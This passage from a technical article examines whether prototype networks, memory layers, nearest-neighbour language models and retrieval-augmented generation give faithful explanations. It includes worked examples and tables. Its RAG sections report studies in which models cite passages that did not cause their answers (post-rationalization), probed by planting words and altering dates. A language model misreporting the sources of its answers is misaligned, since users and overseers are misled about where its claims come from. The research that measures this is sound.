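Real displays show a few prototypes. ProtoPNet's designers recommended showing a fixed number, in practice the number of prototypes per class, which is usually ten. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) assesses only the top five for each image because users normally see only a few.

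### Facts that settle the label

Researchers in formal explainability look for sufficient explanations, which are sets of facts that guarantee the prediction. These facts are usually about the input, so the explanation for an image is usually a set of pixels. People learn little from such a set, and searching for it takes a lot of computation.

Soria and colleagues apply the same idea to the network's internal vectors. Their abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about matches such that every internal state satisfying them yields the same label. ("Latent" refers to the internal vectors, and "abductive" to reasoning backwards from an outcome to facts that would account for it.) In symbols, if the network gave the label *c* to the original picture, then

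for every input x: x satisfies the facts ⇒ label(x) = c

ProtoPNet always has a sufficient explanation, meaning one that guarantees the label, because the full set of scores determines the label. This can fail when inputs vary in length. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method of quoting parts of an input can always be sufficient if one input can contain another with a different label. For example, the negative review "not great" contains the positive review "great", so quoting "great" doesn't guarantee a positive label. The same holds for a memory bank that can grow, where a list of the stored patterns can't guarantee the decision unless it also states that there are no others.

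### Adding matches until no rival can win

The simplest algorithm extends the usual display, one prototype at a time:

1. Put the prototype with the highest score on the list.
2. Hold the listed scores at their actual values, and let every other prototype have any score between 0 and the lowest score on the list.
3. For each rival class, choose the unlisted scores that help it most. A prototype gets the upper limit if it counts at least as much for the rival as for the predicted class, and 0 otherwise.
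4. If a rival could still win, add the next strongest match and repeat.

For picture A, the list starts with the royal beak, which scores 8, so the other four scores can be anything up to 8. "Emperor" does best if its beak, its neck patch and the black back all score 8 and the royal crests score 0, and it then wins by 216 to 120. Adding the neck patch, which scores 3, limits the remaining three scores to 3. In the best case for "emperor", it now gets 81 and "royal" gets 95, so these two matches guarantee "royal penguin". Picture B no longer fits the explanation, because its neck patch scores 7.

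Adding the neck patch is enough to guarantee the decision, even though the patch is evidence for the other species. It is the second-strongest match and scores only 3, so no weaker match can score above 3. A display that showed only prototypes favouring the predicted label would have left it out.

Two other versions of the algorithm use distances between prototypes, and each item on their lists pairs an image patch with a prototype. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be at a distance between 4 and 6 from the second. Each listed distance therefore limits many unlisted ones. The more elaborate version calculates a sphere that must contain the patch and shrinks it as distances are added. Both versions finish by removing every pair that isn't needed for the guarantee.

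### How long the lists are

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows how many prototypes the simplest algorithm had to list on average.

| Data | Prototypes available | All predictions | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
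| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB-200 birds | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Using distances helped on CIFAR-10, where the triangle version needed only 8.7 patch-prototype pairs on average. On the bird images, it needed 671 pairs for correct predictions and all 98,000 (49 patches × 2,000 prototypes) for incorrect ones.

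A simplified case shows why the lists of bird prototypes get so long. Suppose each species has ten prototypes, each prototype counts 1 for its own species and 0 for the others, and a photograph shows only the bird's head. Five of the predicted species' prototypes score 4 each, for a total of 20, and the five for feet and tail score close to 0. A rival species with no prototypes on the list could still have ten that score just below the lowest listed score. The decision is therefore guaranteed only once the lowest listed score is down to 2, because ten prototypes that each score below 2 total less than 20. By then the list includes every prototype of any species that scores above 2, which could easily be a few hundred. Most of them belong to neither the predicted species nor its closest rival.

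If the ten strongest matches were exactly the predicted species' ten prototypes, they would always be enough to guarantee the decision under these weights, because no other species' ten prototypes could add up to more. Very long lists suggest that prototypes of many species are mixed together near the top of the ranking.

Wrong predictions probably need longer lists because the winning class tends to have a smaller lead, so the limit has to fall further to rule out every other class. Soria and colleagues suggest using list length as a sign of uncertainty, but they do not test whether it adds information beyond the lead, which takes much less computation.

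### Whether nearly all top-ten lists mislead

From these averages, Soria and colleagues conclude that "nearly all original ProtoPNet explanations" are misleading, or at least optimistic. The averages support this for CIFAR-100. No list can exceed 1,000 prototypes, so an average of 897 is possible only if at least 89% of the images need more than ten. But the average for Stanford Cars would be possible even if ten were enough for 99% of the photographs and the rest needed very long lists. Settling the matter would require counting the images for which ten are enough.

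A more basic problem with the word "misleading" is that the definition of an abductive latent explanation concerns inputs, but the algorithm checks every combination of scores within the limits, including combinations that no photograph could produce. For example, two prototypes of different species may be almost the same vector, so they must get almost the same score, yet the simplest algorithm can set one to the upper limit and the other to 0. Even picture B is only a row of numbers, not an actual photograph. When a top-ten list fails the check, the algorithm has found no guarantee, but it hasn't shown that some photograph has the same ten matches and a different label.

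Testing the definition only on real photographs would let almost any list pass, even a list of one. The listed scores have to be exactly equal, and two different photographs will hardly ever share even one score to the last decimal place.

Research on simpler classifiers gives an idea of how much impossible combinations of facts lengthen explanations. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extracted rules from training data, such as "anyone listed as a husband is married", and ignored all combinations that broke them. The average explanation shrank from 7.51 facts to 3.00 for a small neural network that predicts incomes from census data, and from 7.01 to 4.01 for one that predicts reoffending. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, also define explanations that respect such constraints,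 and explanations that can be computed from a sample of data instead of all possible inputs.

The stricter guarantee is still useful if someone may be trying to fool the network, because an attacker can produce internal states that ordinary photographs would not, as Hoffmann and colleagues showed with invisible noise. It is stricter than necessary for a birdwatcher who wants to know why the network labelled an ordinary photograph as it did.

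### Measuring the typical case

A weaker standard requires only that the stated facts make the prediction very likely, which can take far fewer facts. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that adds up points for 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first feature adds 1,000 points, each of the others adds 1, and the classifier answers "yes" at 1,250 points or more. If an input has all the features, guaranteeing a "yes" requires stating 251 of them, the first and any 250 others. But if the other 999 features are decided by fair coin flips, the first one alone makes "yes" more than 99.9999% likely, since about 500 of the others are typically present.

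ProtoPNet's final layer also adds up weighted scores, so its lists might shrink in a similar way. But prototype scores are not independent coin flips, and the result depends on assumptions about the unlisted scores. The definition in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) allows the remaining features to be drawn from any distribution, including one that imitates real data.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose a measure that needs no invented inputs. Like Watson and colleagues, they treat sufficiency as a proportion. For a bird display, sufficiency would be the share of other photographs fitting the same explanation that the network gave the same label.

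To make this work, the designer has to state the facts loosely enough for other photographs to fit them. An exact list of ten scores would hardly ever recur among the 11,788 photographs in the bird collection, and Dasgupta and colleagues warn that nobody can verify faithfulness when there are too many different explanations. The designer could require only the same three prototypes at the top, with scores within 10% of the originals. Another option is to keep the ten listed scores and fill in the other 1,990 from other photographs, but that may bring back the impossible combinations.

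### Sparser and better separated memories

In a memory that takes a plain vote among labels, the guarantee is easy to check because the retrieval weights add up to 1. A list is sufficient if

listed weight for the predicted label > listed weight for any rival + all unlisted weight

In the 2,500-slot softmax bank, a single slot with more than half the weight guarantees the decision. But if the best slot has only 3% and the others spread their weight about evenly over ten labels, the guarantee would take roughly 2,000 slots. With sparsemax, the few slots that receive any weight are always enough, because the rest have zero weight. Sparse retrieval therefore shortens the list of patterns needed in this kind of network. If the network also has a path that bypasses the memory, the guarantee must limit what that path can contribute as well.

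The evidence is less clear for prototype networks. *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) applied the simplest algorithm to several designs. The table shows the average number of prototypes listed.

| Network | Birds | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| Gaussian prototypes | 95 | 257 | 63 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | not trained | not trained |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 | about 16 |
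| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 |

(The figure for TesNet on pets assumes ten prototypes per class, of which it needed 4.4%.)

PIP-Net, the sparse design, connects each class to only a few prototypes in its final layer. It also applies softmax to each patch's prototype scores, so if the listed prototypes account for 0.95 of a patch's total, no other prototype can score above 0.05 there. Its lists are by far the shortest on birds but longer than ProtoPNet's on pets. A different algorithm, which starts from PIP-Net's non-zero connections, reduced the pet lists to 30 but lengthened the bird lists from 2.3% of the prototypes to 28%. List length therefore depends on the method of proof as well as on the network.

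TesNet is a useful test of better separation because it is trained to make its prototypes represent concepts that do not overlap. It needs far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet to guarantee a decision on birds and pets, but more on flowers. The designs differ in too many ways to attribute these differences to separation or sparsity alone. The number also varies within one design: the two bird ProtoPNets, both about 84% accurate, needed 239 and 314 prototypes. A better experiment would change only the separation term in training.

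A decision tree avoids the problem of unlisted prototypes. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, describe ProtoTree, which checks at each branch whether one prototype is present in the photograph. The trained tree sends each photograph down all branches with different weights, but it can be made to follow a single path without losing accuracy. On the 200 bird species, a path has about eight checks, drawn from roughly 200 prototypes. The results of those eight checks guarantee the label, because the tree uses nothing else. A person looking at the displayed boxes might still judge differently whether the prototypes are present, since ProtoTree was among the networks that Sacha and colleagues misled by altering pixels outside the box.

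## Language models that read from a memory

An image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, but a language model repeatedly chooses the next word (strictly, the next token) from a vocabulary of many thousands, so an explanation by retrieval has to cover each word separately. Researchers use "memory" for at least four things in language models: the weights of the feed-forward layers, slots that a model fills while it reads, a store of contexts from the training text, and documents that a search program adds to the prompt. Anyone can read the documents, but the feed-forward weights need a lot of interpretation. In all four cases, understanding the retrieved content does not establish that it produced the word.

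### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process the vector at each word separately. The feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write each of them as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

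Here x is the vector at the current word, the rows kᵢ of K are keys and the rows vᵢ of V are values. Each key and its value form one memory cell. The function f is often ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero. If f were softmax, this would be the kind of memory in the cat-and-dog example. The transformer's inventors had already pointed out the resemblance, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022).

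Like ProtoPNet's scores, the coefficients f(x · kᵢ) do not sum to a fixed total. The keys and values are also freely learned vectors, so a key has no text attached, and researchers have to find out which inputs activate it.

Geva and colleagues examined 160 keys, ten from each layer of a 16-layer model with 4,096 cells per layer. They ran the training text through the model and kept the 25 passages that gave each key its highest coefficients. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6. A key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", one in the 13th layer to passages that stop partway through a time range, and one in the 16th to passages about television shows. Depending on the layer, 65% to 80% of the passages matched at least one pattern.

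These labels describe a key only at its most active, because they are based on the 25 passages that activate it most in a text of over 100 million tokens. A key may respond to quite different things at moderate levels of activation, which are far more common. The experiment also didn't compare the keys with random directions in the vector space. The passages closest to a random direction might share patterns too, since similar texts tend to have similar vectors.

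The values are harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the matrix that the model uses to score output words, which gave a ranking of the vocabulary. If a cell stored a rule about which word follows a certain kind of text, the top-ranked word should match the word that followed the passage that best matched the key. In the first ten layers, it almost never did. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to only 3.5%, though this was far above the chance rate of 0.0004%.

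### Why no single cell explains a word

A typical input activates 10% to 50% of a layer's cells, or roughly 400 to 2,000. Geva and colleagues compared the top word of the layer's summed output with each cell's top word. In each layer, for at least about 68% of 4,000 test passages, no cell had the same top word as the layer.

Adding the cells' scores can easily put a word first that no single cell ranks first. Suppose one active cell gives "dog" 3 points, "cat" 2 and "car" 0, while another gives "car" 3, "cat" 2 and "dog" 0. The sum puts "cat" first with 4 points, but a list of the strongest cells would suggest "dog" or "car". In 60% of the cases where some cell did agree with its layer, the word was an easy, common one such as "the" or "of".

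A skip connection then adds the layer's output to a running total. For about a third of the passages, the model's final word already ranked first in this total in the bottom few layers. When a feed-forward layer changed the top word, the new one was rarely the layer's own top word and usually a third word, as "cat" was in the example. So even a complete list of a layer's active cells would explain only a correction to a prediction that came largely from elsewhere.

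All of these findings come from reading the cells. Geva and colleagues deleted words from the input to see how the coefficients changed, but they did not switch off cells and measure the effect on the output.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Other researchers have intervened inside language models to find where they store facts. In causal tracing, they garble the subject of a factual sentence, restore the model's original internal state at one layer at a time, and see which layer brings back the right answer. Editing methods rewrite the weights of a feed-forward layer so that the model outputs a different fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer to edit, although one would expect an edit to work best at the layer that tracing singles out.

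One possible reason is that each layer adds a vector to a running total, and any layer can add one large enough to outweigh the others. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can change the answer, but not that the layer had stored it. The same caution applied to the image classifier's shuffled memory.

A feed-forward layer may not retrieve anything. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, points out that any multiplication by a matrix can be read in two equivalent ways. Either each output number combines all the input numbers, as when a network detects a circle from edges, or each input number scales a stored row, as when a model recalls that Michael Jordan plays basketball. To tell recall from combination, Beckmann suggests dividing the largest weight leading to an output feature by the sum of all the weights leading to it, ignoring signs. Weights of 0.9,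 0.05 and 0.05 give a ratio of 0.9, which suggests that a single trigger recalls a stored association. Ten equal weights give 0.1, which suggests combination. Whether trained networks divide cleanly in this way is an open question.

Researchers still find the cells useful. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with separate networks trained to split a model's activity into readable parts, and concludes that the model's own cells are almost as easy to interpret. That result is about how well the cells can be labelled, not what effect they have on the model's output. Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested cause and effect in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* by swapping the values in attention layers between pairs of prompts. The models tended to answer as if they had received the other prompt.

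### Slots that the model writes while it reads

In some newer designs, the memory has addresses, and a program can record what the model wrote to each one. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) adds a memory layer of this kind to small language models. The layer has 262,144 slots, too many to check for every query. It therefore splits the query in half and compares each half with its own set of 512 half-keys, which takes 1,024 comparisons in total. Each pair of half-keys, one from each set, is the address of one slot, and 512 × 512 = 262,144. The layer keeps the eight best half-keys from each set, scores each of the 64 possible pairs by adding its two half-key scores, and reads the eight slots with the highest scores.

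The score of a half-key is −log(0.001 + d²), where *d* is its distance from its half of the query. Softmax undoes the logarithm, so a slot's retrieval weight is proportional to

1 / ((0.001 + d₁²)(0.001 + d₂²))

Halving either squared distance roughly doubles the weight. The layer then mixes the readout with a vector *v* that it computes directly from its input:

output = g × readout + (1 − g) × v

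The model computes the gate *g*, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each token. The second term is a path that bypasses the memory, like those in the image classifiers.

The layer still writes to its slots after training. By default, after processing 512 tokens, it adjusts the values it read so that a similar query will later produce a readout closer to the vector of the token that followed. If the model read a slot once, the slot's value moves by the gate *g* times the retrieval weight wᵢ times the error. The readout therefore closes a fraction *g* Σ wᵢ² of the gap. With a gate of 1, it closes the whole gap if one slot holds all the weight, but only an eighth of it if eight slots share the weight equally.

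This arithmetic may partly explain why the models benefit from reading a text several times. In one task, Zhao and Jones hid five entries in a text of about 4,000 tokens, each pairing a short code with a six-digit number, and asked for the number that belonged to one code. Among models without unrestricted attention, accuracy was often below 10% after one reading and above 50% after two. Further readings raised it above 70%.

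### What the slot display shows

Zhao and Jones say the layer has "inherent interpretability", because one can trace retrieved information back to particular tokens. Their main example is a model that had read the text four times and correctly answered 964876. For each digit, they list the eight slots the model read in each of two layers, along with the token last written to each slot and the words around it.

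For the first digit, 7 of the 16 slots point to the right number, and several others point to the numbers of other codes. For the second digit, 13 of the 16 are right. These traces are much more specific than a label such as "television shows", since they lead to a single place in the text. But the list doesn't include the retrieval weights, so a reader can't tell whether the seven correct slots outweighed the other nine. It also shows only one token per slot, although several tokens can write to the same slot and each write only adjusts its contents.

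In this analysis, Zhao and Jones displayed the slots but did not remove any, so the correct digits might have reached the output through other layers that process the same text. To check this, one could erase the slots that point to 964876 in one run, erase the same number of other slots in a second run, and compare the answers.

They did intervene on the memory as a whole by freezing it, so that the models could read the slots but write nothing new. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose significantly on two collections of long texts and changed less on a collection of shorter ones. New writes therefore help with long texts on average, but the experiment doesn't show which slot produced which digit. In models with unrestricted attention, the gates were mostly near zero, so these models had learned to ignore the memory, even though a program could still print the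 eight slots they read for every token.

### A language model with a known share of memory

The nearest-neighbour language model makes the memory's part in each word explicit. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Generalization through Memorization*. The store has one entry for every position in the training text. The key is the vector that the model computes from the preceding words, and the value is the word that actually came next. To predict a new word, the program finds the nearest keys, weights them by a softmax over their negative distances, and adds up the weights for each word. It then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

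p(word) = λ × p_memory(word) + (1 − λ) × p_model(word)

In the main experiment on Wikipedia text, λ was 0.25 and the program read the 1,024 nearest entries. An example with three entries shows how the mixture works.

Suppose the text so far is "After school she practises the", and the nearest stored contexts lie at distances 1, 2 and 3. In the training text, "piano" followed the first two and "violin" followed the third. The weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the same as for the two cats and the dog, so the memory gives "piano" a probability of 0.910 and "violin" 0.090. The table shows the results for λ = 0.25 and three different predictions from the model itself.

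| Model alone: piano, violin | Mixture: piano, violin | Output | Memory's share of the output word's probability | Output without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.50 | 0.378, 0.398 | violin | 6% | violin |
| 0.20, 0.40 | 0.378, 0.323 | piano | 60% | violin |
| 0.45, 0.20 | 0.565, 0.173 | piano | 40% | piano |

The program retrieves the same three contexts in every row, so displaying them would give the same result each time. In the first row, the contexts mostly favour a word that the model did not choose. In the second, the memory determines the answer. In the third, the memory supplies 40% of the probability, but the model would have chosen "piano" without it. A large share therefore does not show that the memory was necessary, but the program can check whether it was for every word by setting λ to zero.

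One can also delete single entries from the memory. In the second row, deleting the closest context lowers the memory's probability for "piano" from 0.910 to 0.731. The mixture then gives "piano" 0.333 and "violin" 0.367, so the output changes to "violin".

Of the four kinds of memory, this one is the most similar to the image classifiers that vote among stored labels. Its values are words with a fixed meaning, its keys can be traced to real sentences, and its contribution can be calculated. Like those classifiers, it depends on the encoder, which here is the language model itself. In the Wikipedia experiment, that model had learned from the same text that was stored in the memory.

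### Passages that support an answer and passages that produced it

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to a question and puts them into the prompt. The model then writes an answer with citations. The retrieved content is ordinary text, so a reader can check whether a cited passage supports the answer. But the model can also answer many questions from what it learned in training, without using the passages.

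*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also causally influenced the statement. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a passage that confirms it. If the model took the answer from training and then looked for a passage that agreed, the citation is correct but not faithful. The paper calls this post-rationalization. Nobody can detect it from the text alone, because a faithful answer would look the same.

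To provoke it, they took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, and appended them to other passages. The model then cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added the control that the original test lacked. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

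With relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 2.9% on a set about web pages. The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. Counting any citation of such a passage gave rates of 79% to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them, so the high rates were not evidence that the words attracted citations. Three search agents trained with reinforcement learning to give correct answers did no better than the model they started from, though the experiment would probably have missed differences below about seven percentage points.

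These tests show that a few matching words can make the model cite a passage. Normal passages don't contain planted words, so the tests don't confirm Khan and Bhuyan's suggestion that one citation in seven is unfaithful in normal use. The tests also don't show where the answer came from. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article about him both times and then attached the wrong citation number.

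In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) copied internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one, and recorded how the tendency to cite changed. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document mentioned the same entity as the question. The model's state at the answer word was not among the main influences. Amplifying the parts of the model involved in citing by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were right. Citing and answering therefore seem to run partly in parallel, at least for this model and for short factual questions.

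### Changing the fact in the passage

A direct way to find out where an answer came from is to change the fact in the passages and ask again. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this in *Cited but Unused*, mostly with dates. The model used the passages if its new answer contains the false date, and relied on its own parameters if the answer still contains the original one. In one case, they changed a film's date from 1977 to 1952 in the passages, but the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of them. In another, a model followed the altered passages and reported that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967.

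The models kept the original value in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases with a clear result. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

The rates depend a lot on details of the test. When Abbas and colleagues first ran it, they forgot to change the titles of the passages, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 18.7% instead of 8.2%. For the same model, the rate was 4.6% when they moved a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. The test therefore partly measures whether a model rejects implausible dates, which is often sensible. In about a quarter of all cases, the 14-billion-parameter model reported the false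 value and also objected that the source looked wrong.

The test also can't fully show what happened in the original answer, when the passages and the model's own knowledge agreed. Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without passages, and by their figures, its claims divide as follows.

| | Followed the changed passage | Kept the original value |
|---|---|---|
| Could give the value without passages | 191 | 29 |
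| Could not | 199 | 6 |

The 199 claims are the clearest cases of retrieval, because the model needed the passages and changed its answer when they changed. The 191 claims, 45% of the total, are like the two cat photographs, where either one was enough. The passages could override the model's knowledge, but the model would have given the same answer without them. It is defensible to call such a citation the source of the answer, because changing the passage changed the output, but wrong to say that the model needed it.

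### Checking citations without changing the passages

Many evaluations use a program that judges whether a passage implies a claim. Abbas and colleagues found that such programs did no better than chance at distinguishing answers a model gave from memory from those it took from passages. For the main program, the area under the curve was between 0.45 and 0.55 on all six models. They attribute this to the logic of the check, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer.

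That argument holds for ordinary use, where even a perfect checker would find that the passage supports the answer, but it doesn't explain this result. For Qwen2.5-7B, the altered passages given to the checker never contained the value that the model gave when it answered from memory, so a competent checker should have detected the mismatch. The experiment mainly shows that the checkers fail to detect a wrong date.

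Deleting one passage at a time did only slightly better, with areas of 0.54 to 0.67, probably because other passages or the model's parameters could often supply the same fact. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed token with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. Even these signals mostly show whether the model could have answered without the passages. If a program used them to flag suspicious citations, more than half of its flags would be wrong.

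### Removing what the answer cites

In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) avoided part of this problem by dropping the questions that their model answered correctly without retrieval. They studied an agent that explores a graph of linked entities before it answers. On average, it visited about twelve entities and cited two. The table shows how many of the remaining 25 questions the agent got right after various removals. Two other versions of the agent had to follow stricter citation rules.

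| What remained in the graph | Ordinary agent | Had to submit its evidence first | Could cite only visited entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Everything except the cited entities | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Everything except as many random entities | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Only the cited entities | 17 | 7 | 6 |

Removing the cited entities did much more harm than removing random ones, so the citations identified evidence that mattered. How completely they identified it depended on the agent. With only its cited entities, the ordinary agent answered two fewer questions correctly. Random removal added at least as many correct answers, so this loss may be chance. The other two agents answered 13 and 12 fewer questions correctly. Stricter rules for citing evidently did not make the citations more complete, but this result needs repeating because it comes from 25 questions and one language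 model.

A designer can also try to keep facts out of the parameters. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) tests a model that looks up facts in an external store instead of memorising them. After 12,228 deletions from the store, the model's parameters returned the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time, so such a model can rarely bypass the store for facts kept there. Deleting an entry is still not a perfect test of whether that entry produced an answer, because the model can sometimes recover the fact from the remaining entries.

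## Rewriting an ordinary network as a memory of its training data

The networks described so far had either a built-in memory or layers that there was some reason to treat as one. But a few lines of algebra can rewrite each linear layer of any network trained by gradient descent as a memory that holds the layer's whole training history and retrieves from it for every new input. The rewriting is exact and doesn't change the network. If it works for networks that everybody calls black boxes, then having the form of retrieval can't be what makes a network interpretable.

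### A layer as a sum over its training steps

A linear layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W, which starts at some value W₀. When gradient descent processes a training input xₜ, it adds the matrix eₜxₜᵀ to the weights. Here eₜ is the error signal: the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by minus the learning rate. After T training inputs, the weights are

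W = W₀ + Σ eₜxₜᵀ

so the output for a new input x is

Wx = W₀x + Σ (xₜ · x) eₜ

Each training input now acts as a key, its error signal as the value, and the product xₜ · x as the retrieval weight. Without softmax, these weights can be negative and don't add up to 1. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber call this the dual form of the layer. They trace the mathematics to 1964 and stress that it is not new.

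For example, suppose a layer with two inputs and one output should give 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. Its starting weights W₀ are (0.2, 0), and each error signal is half the gap between the correct output and the actual one. The first training picture, a cat with the vector (1, 1), gives an output of 0.2, so the error signal is 0.4 and the weights become (0.6, 0.4). The second, a dog with the vector (0, 1), gives an output of 0.4, so the error signal is −0.2 and the weights become (0.6, 0.2). For a new picture (1, 2), the layer computes 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.0, and the dual form gives the same answer.

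| Entry | Key | Value | Match with (1, 2) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | | | | 0.2 |
| Step 1, cat | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Step 2, dog | (0, 1) | −0.2 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | | 1.0 |

Now suppose that training continues with a third picture, a cat with the vector (1, 2). The output is already correct, so the error signal is zero. When the new picture arrives, the third picture is identical to it and has the best match, 5, but contributes nothing because its stored value is the error, not the label. A display of the best matches would still put the third picture at the top, making it look like a perfect reason for the output.

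The sum also has a separate entry for each time an example came up in training, so one example can have many entries. In the deeper layers, each key is the vector that the earlier layers computed from the picture at that moment in training, using weights that have since changed.

### The same layer as other memories

The finished weights (0.6, 0.2) do not determine the entries. One training step on a single cat (2, 1), with a learning rate of one third instead of one half, would have produced the same weights. The two networks would do the same arithmetic on every picture, yet in the dual form one retrieves a cat and a dog, and the other retrieves only a cat. The list of entries therefore describes how the weights came about, and can't also describe what the layer does when it decides.

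Irie and colleagues note this non-uniqueness in a remark. Their digit classifier's last layer receives 800 numbers and had 384,000 training entries, so for each output there are at least 383,200 independent ways to change the stored values without changing the layer's response to any input. One can also write the layer as a memory with ten entries, whose keys are the rows of the weight matrix and whose values are the class labels. Irie and colleagues prefer the version with the training history because it connects a prediction to the training data. That is a good reason to choose it, but it doesn't make it the version the network uses.

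### What the weights over training examples showed

Computing the retrieval weights required recording every input to every linear layer during training. The digit classifier has two hidden layers and was trained on 3,000 batches of 128 images, which gives the 384,000 entries. It reached 97% accuracy on MNIST.

Some training images of zeros matched a picture of a 6 as well as or better than the training images of sixes did. Irie and colleagues therefore added up the weights for each class and checked whether the class with the largest total was the one the network predicted. They did this separately for pictures the network classified correctly and incorrectly.

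| Layer | Right: matches the output | Wrong: matches the output | Wrong: matches the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Last | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

The totals follow the network's answer even when it is wrong, which is encouraging. But in the second and last layers, the sum of the products xₜ · x over a class equals the dot product of x with the sum of the class's vectors. The total therefore measures how well the picture matches the average of its class, and in any network that separates the classes well, this match will usually point to the right answer. The total also leaves out the error signals, which are what the layer actually adds up. Weighting the matches by the length of the error signals showed no consistent trend, presumably, according to the paper, because length ignores the signs.

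A second network was trained on both handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, with the same ten outputs for both. For a picture of an ankle boot (class 9), the three best matches in the last layer included handwritten digits, one of them a 9. Matching clothing to digits makes sense in this layer, which has to produce the same output for both, but it is a confusing explanation of why the network classified the picture as a boot.

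A third network learned the digits first and the clothing afterwards, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. It misclassified one clear 1 as a 3, and in the last layer the class with the largest total was class 3 of the clothing, dresses. The dual form still contains all the digits. Leaving the clothing entries out of the sum would restore the network's old accuracy, because this undoes the later updates.

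The text example uses a small recurrent network trained on Wikipedia articles. For a passage about a warship that began "Her principal", the best matches were "Her main", "Her secondary" and "Her primary", all from articles about other warships. A similar sentence about the singer Nina Simone was not among them. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the matches depend on the topic as well as the wording.

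The method needs a recording of the whole training run, so it can't be applied to an already trained network. Irie and colleagues also concede that it shows only which training examples the layer combines, not how the combination becomes a meaningful output.

### Whole networks as kernel machines

The dual form covers one layer at a time. Pedro Domingos made a similar claim about whole networks in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine compares a new input with each training example by a fixed similarity function, the kernel, multiplies each similarity by a fixed coefficient, and adds up the results. For Domingos, two inputs are similar if the same changes to the network's parameters would move both outputs. In symbols, the similarity at time *t* of training is the product of two gradients with respect to the parameters θ:

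Kₜ(x, xₙ) = ∇f(x, θₜ) · ∇f(xₙ, θₜ)

If the training steps are infinitely small, the finished network's output is

f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ Kₜ(x, xₙ) ℓ′ₙ(t) dt

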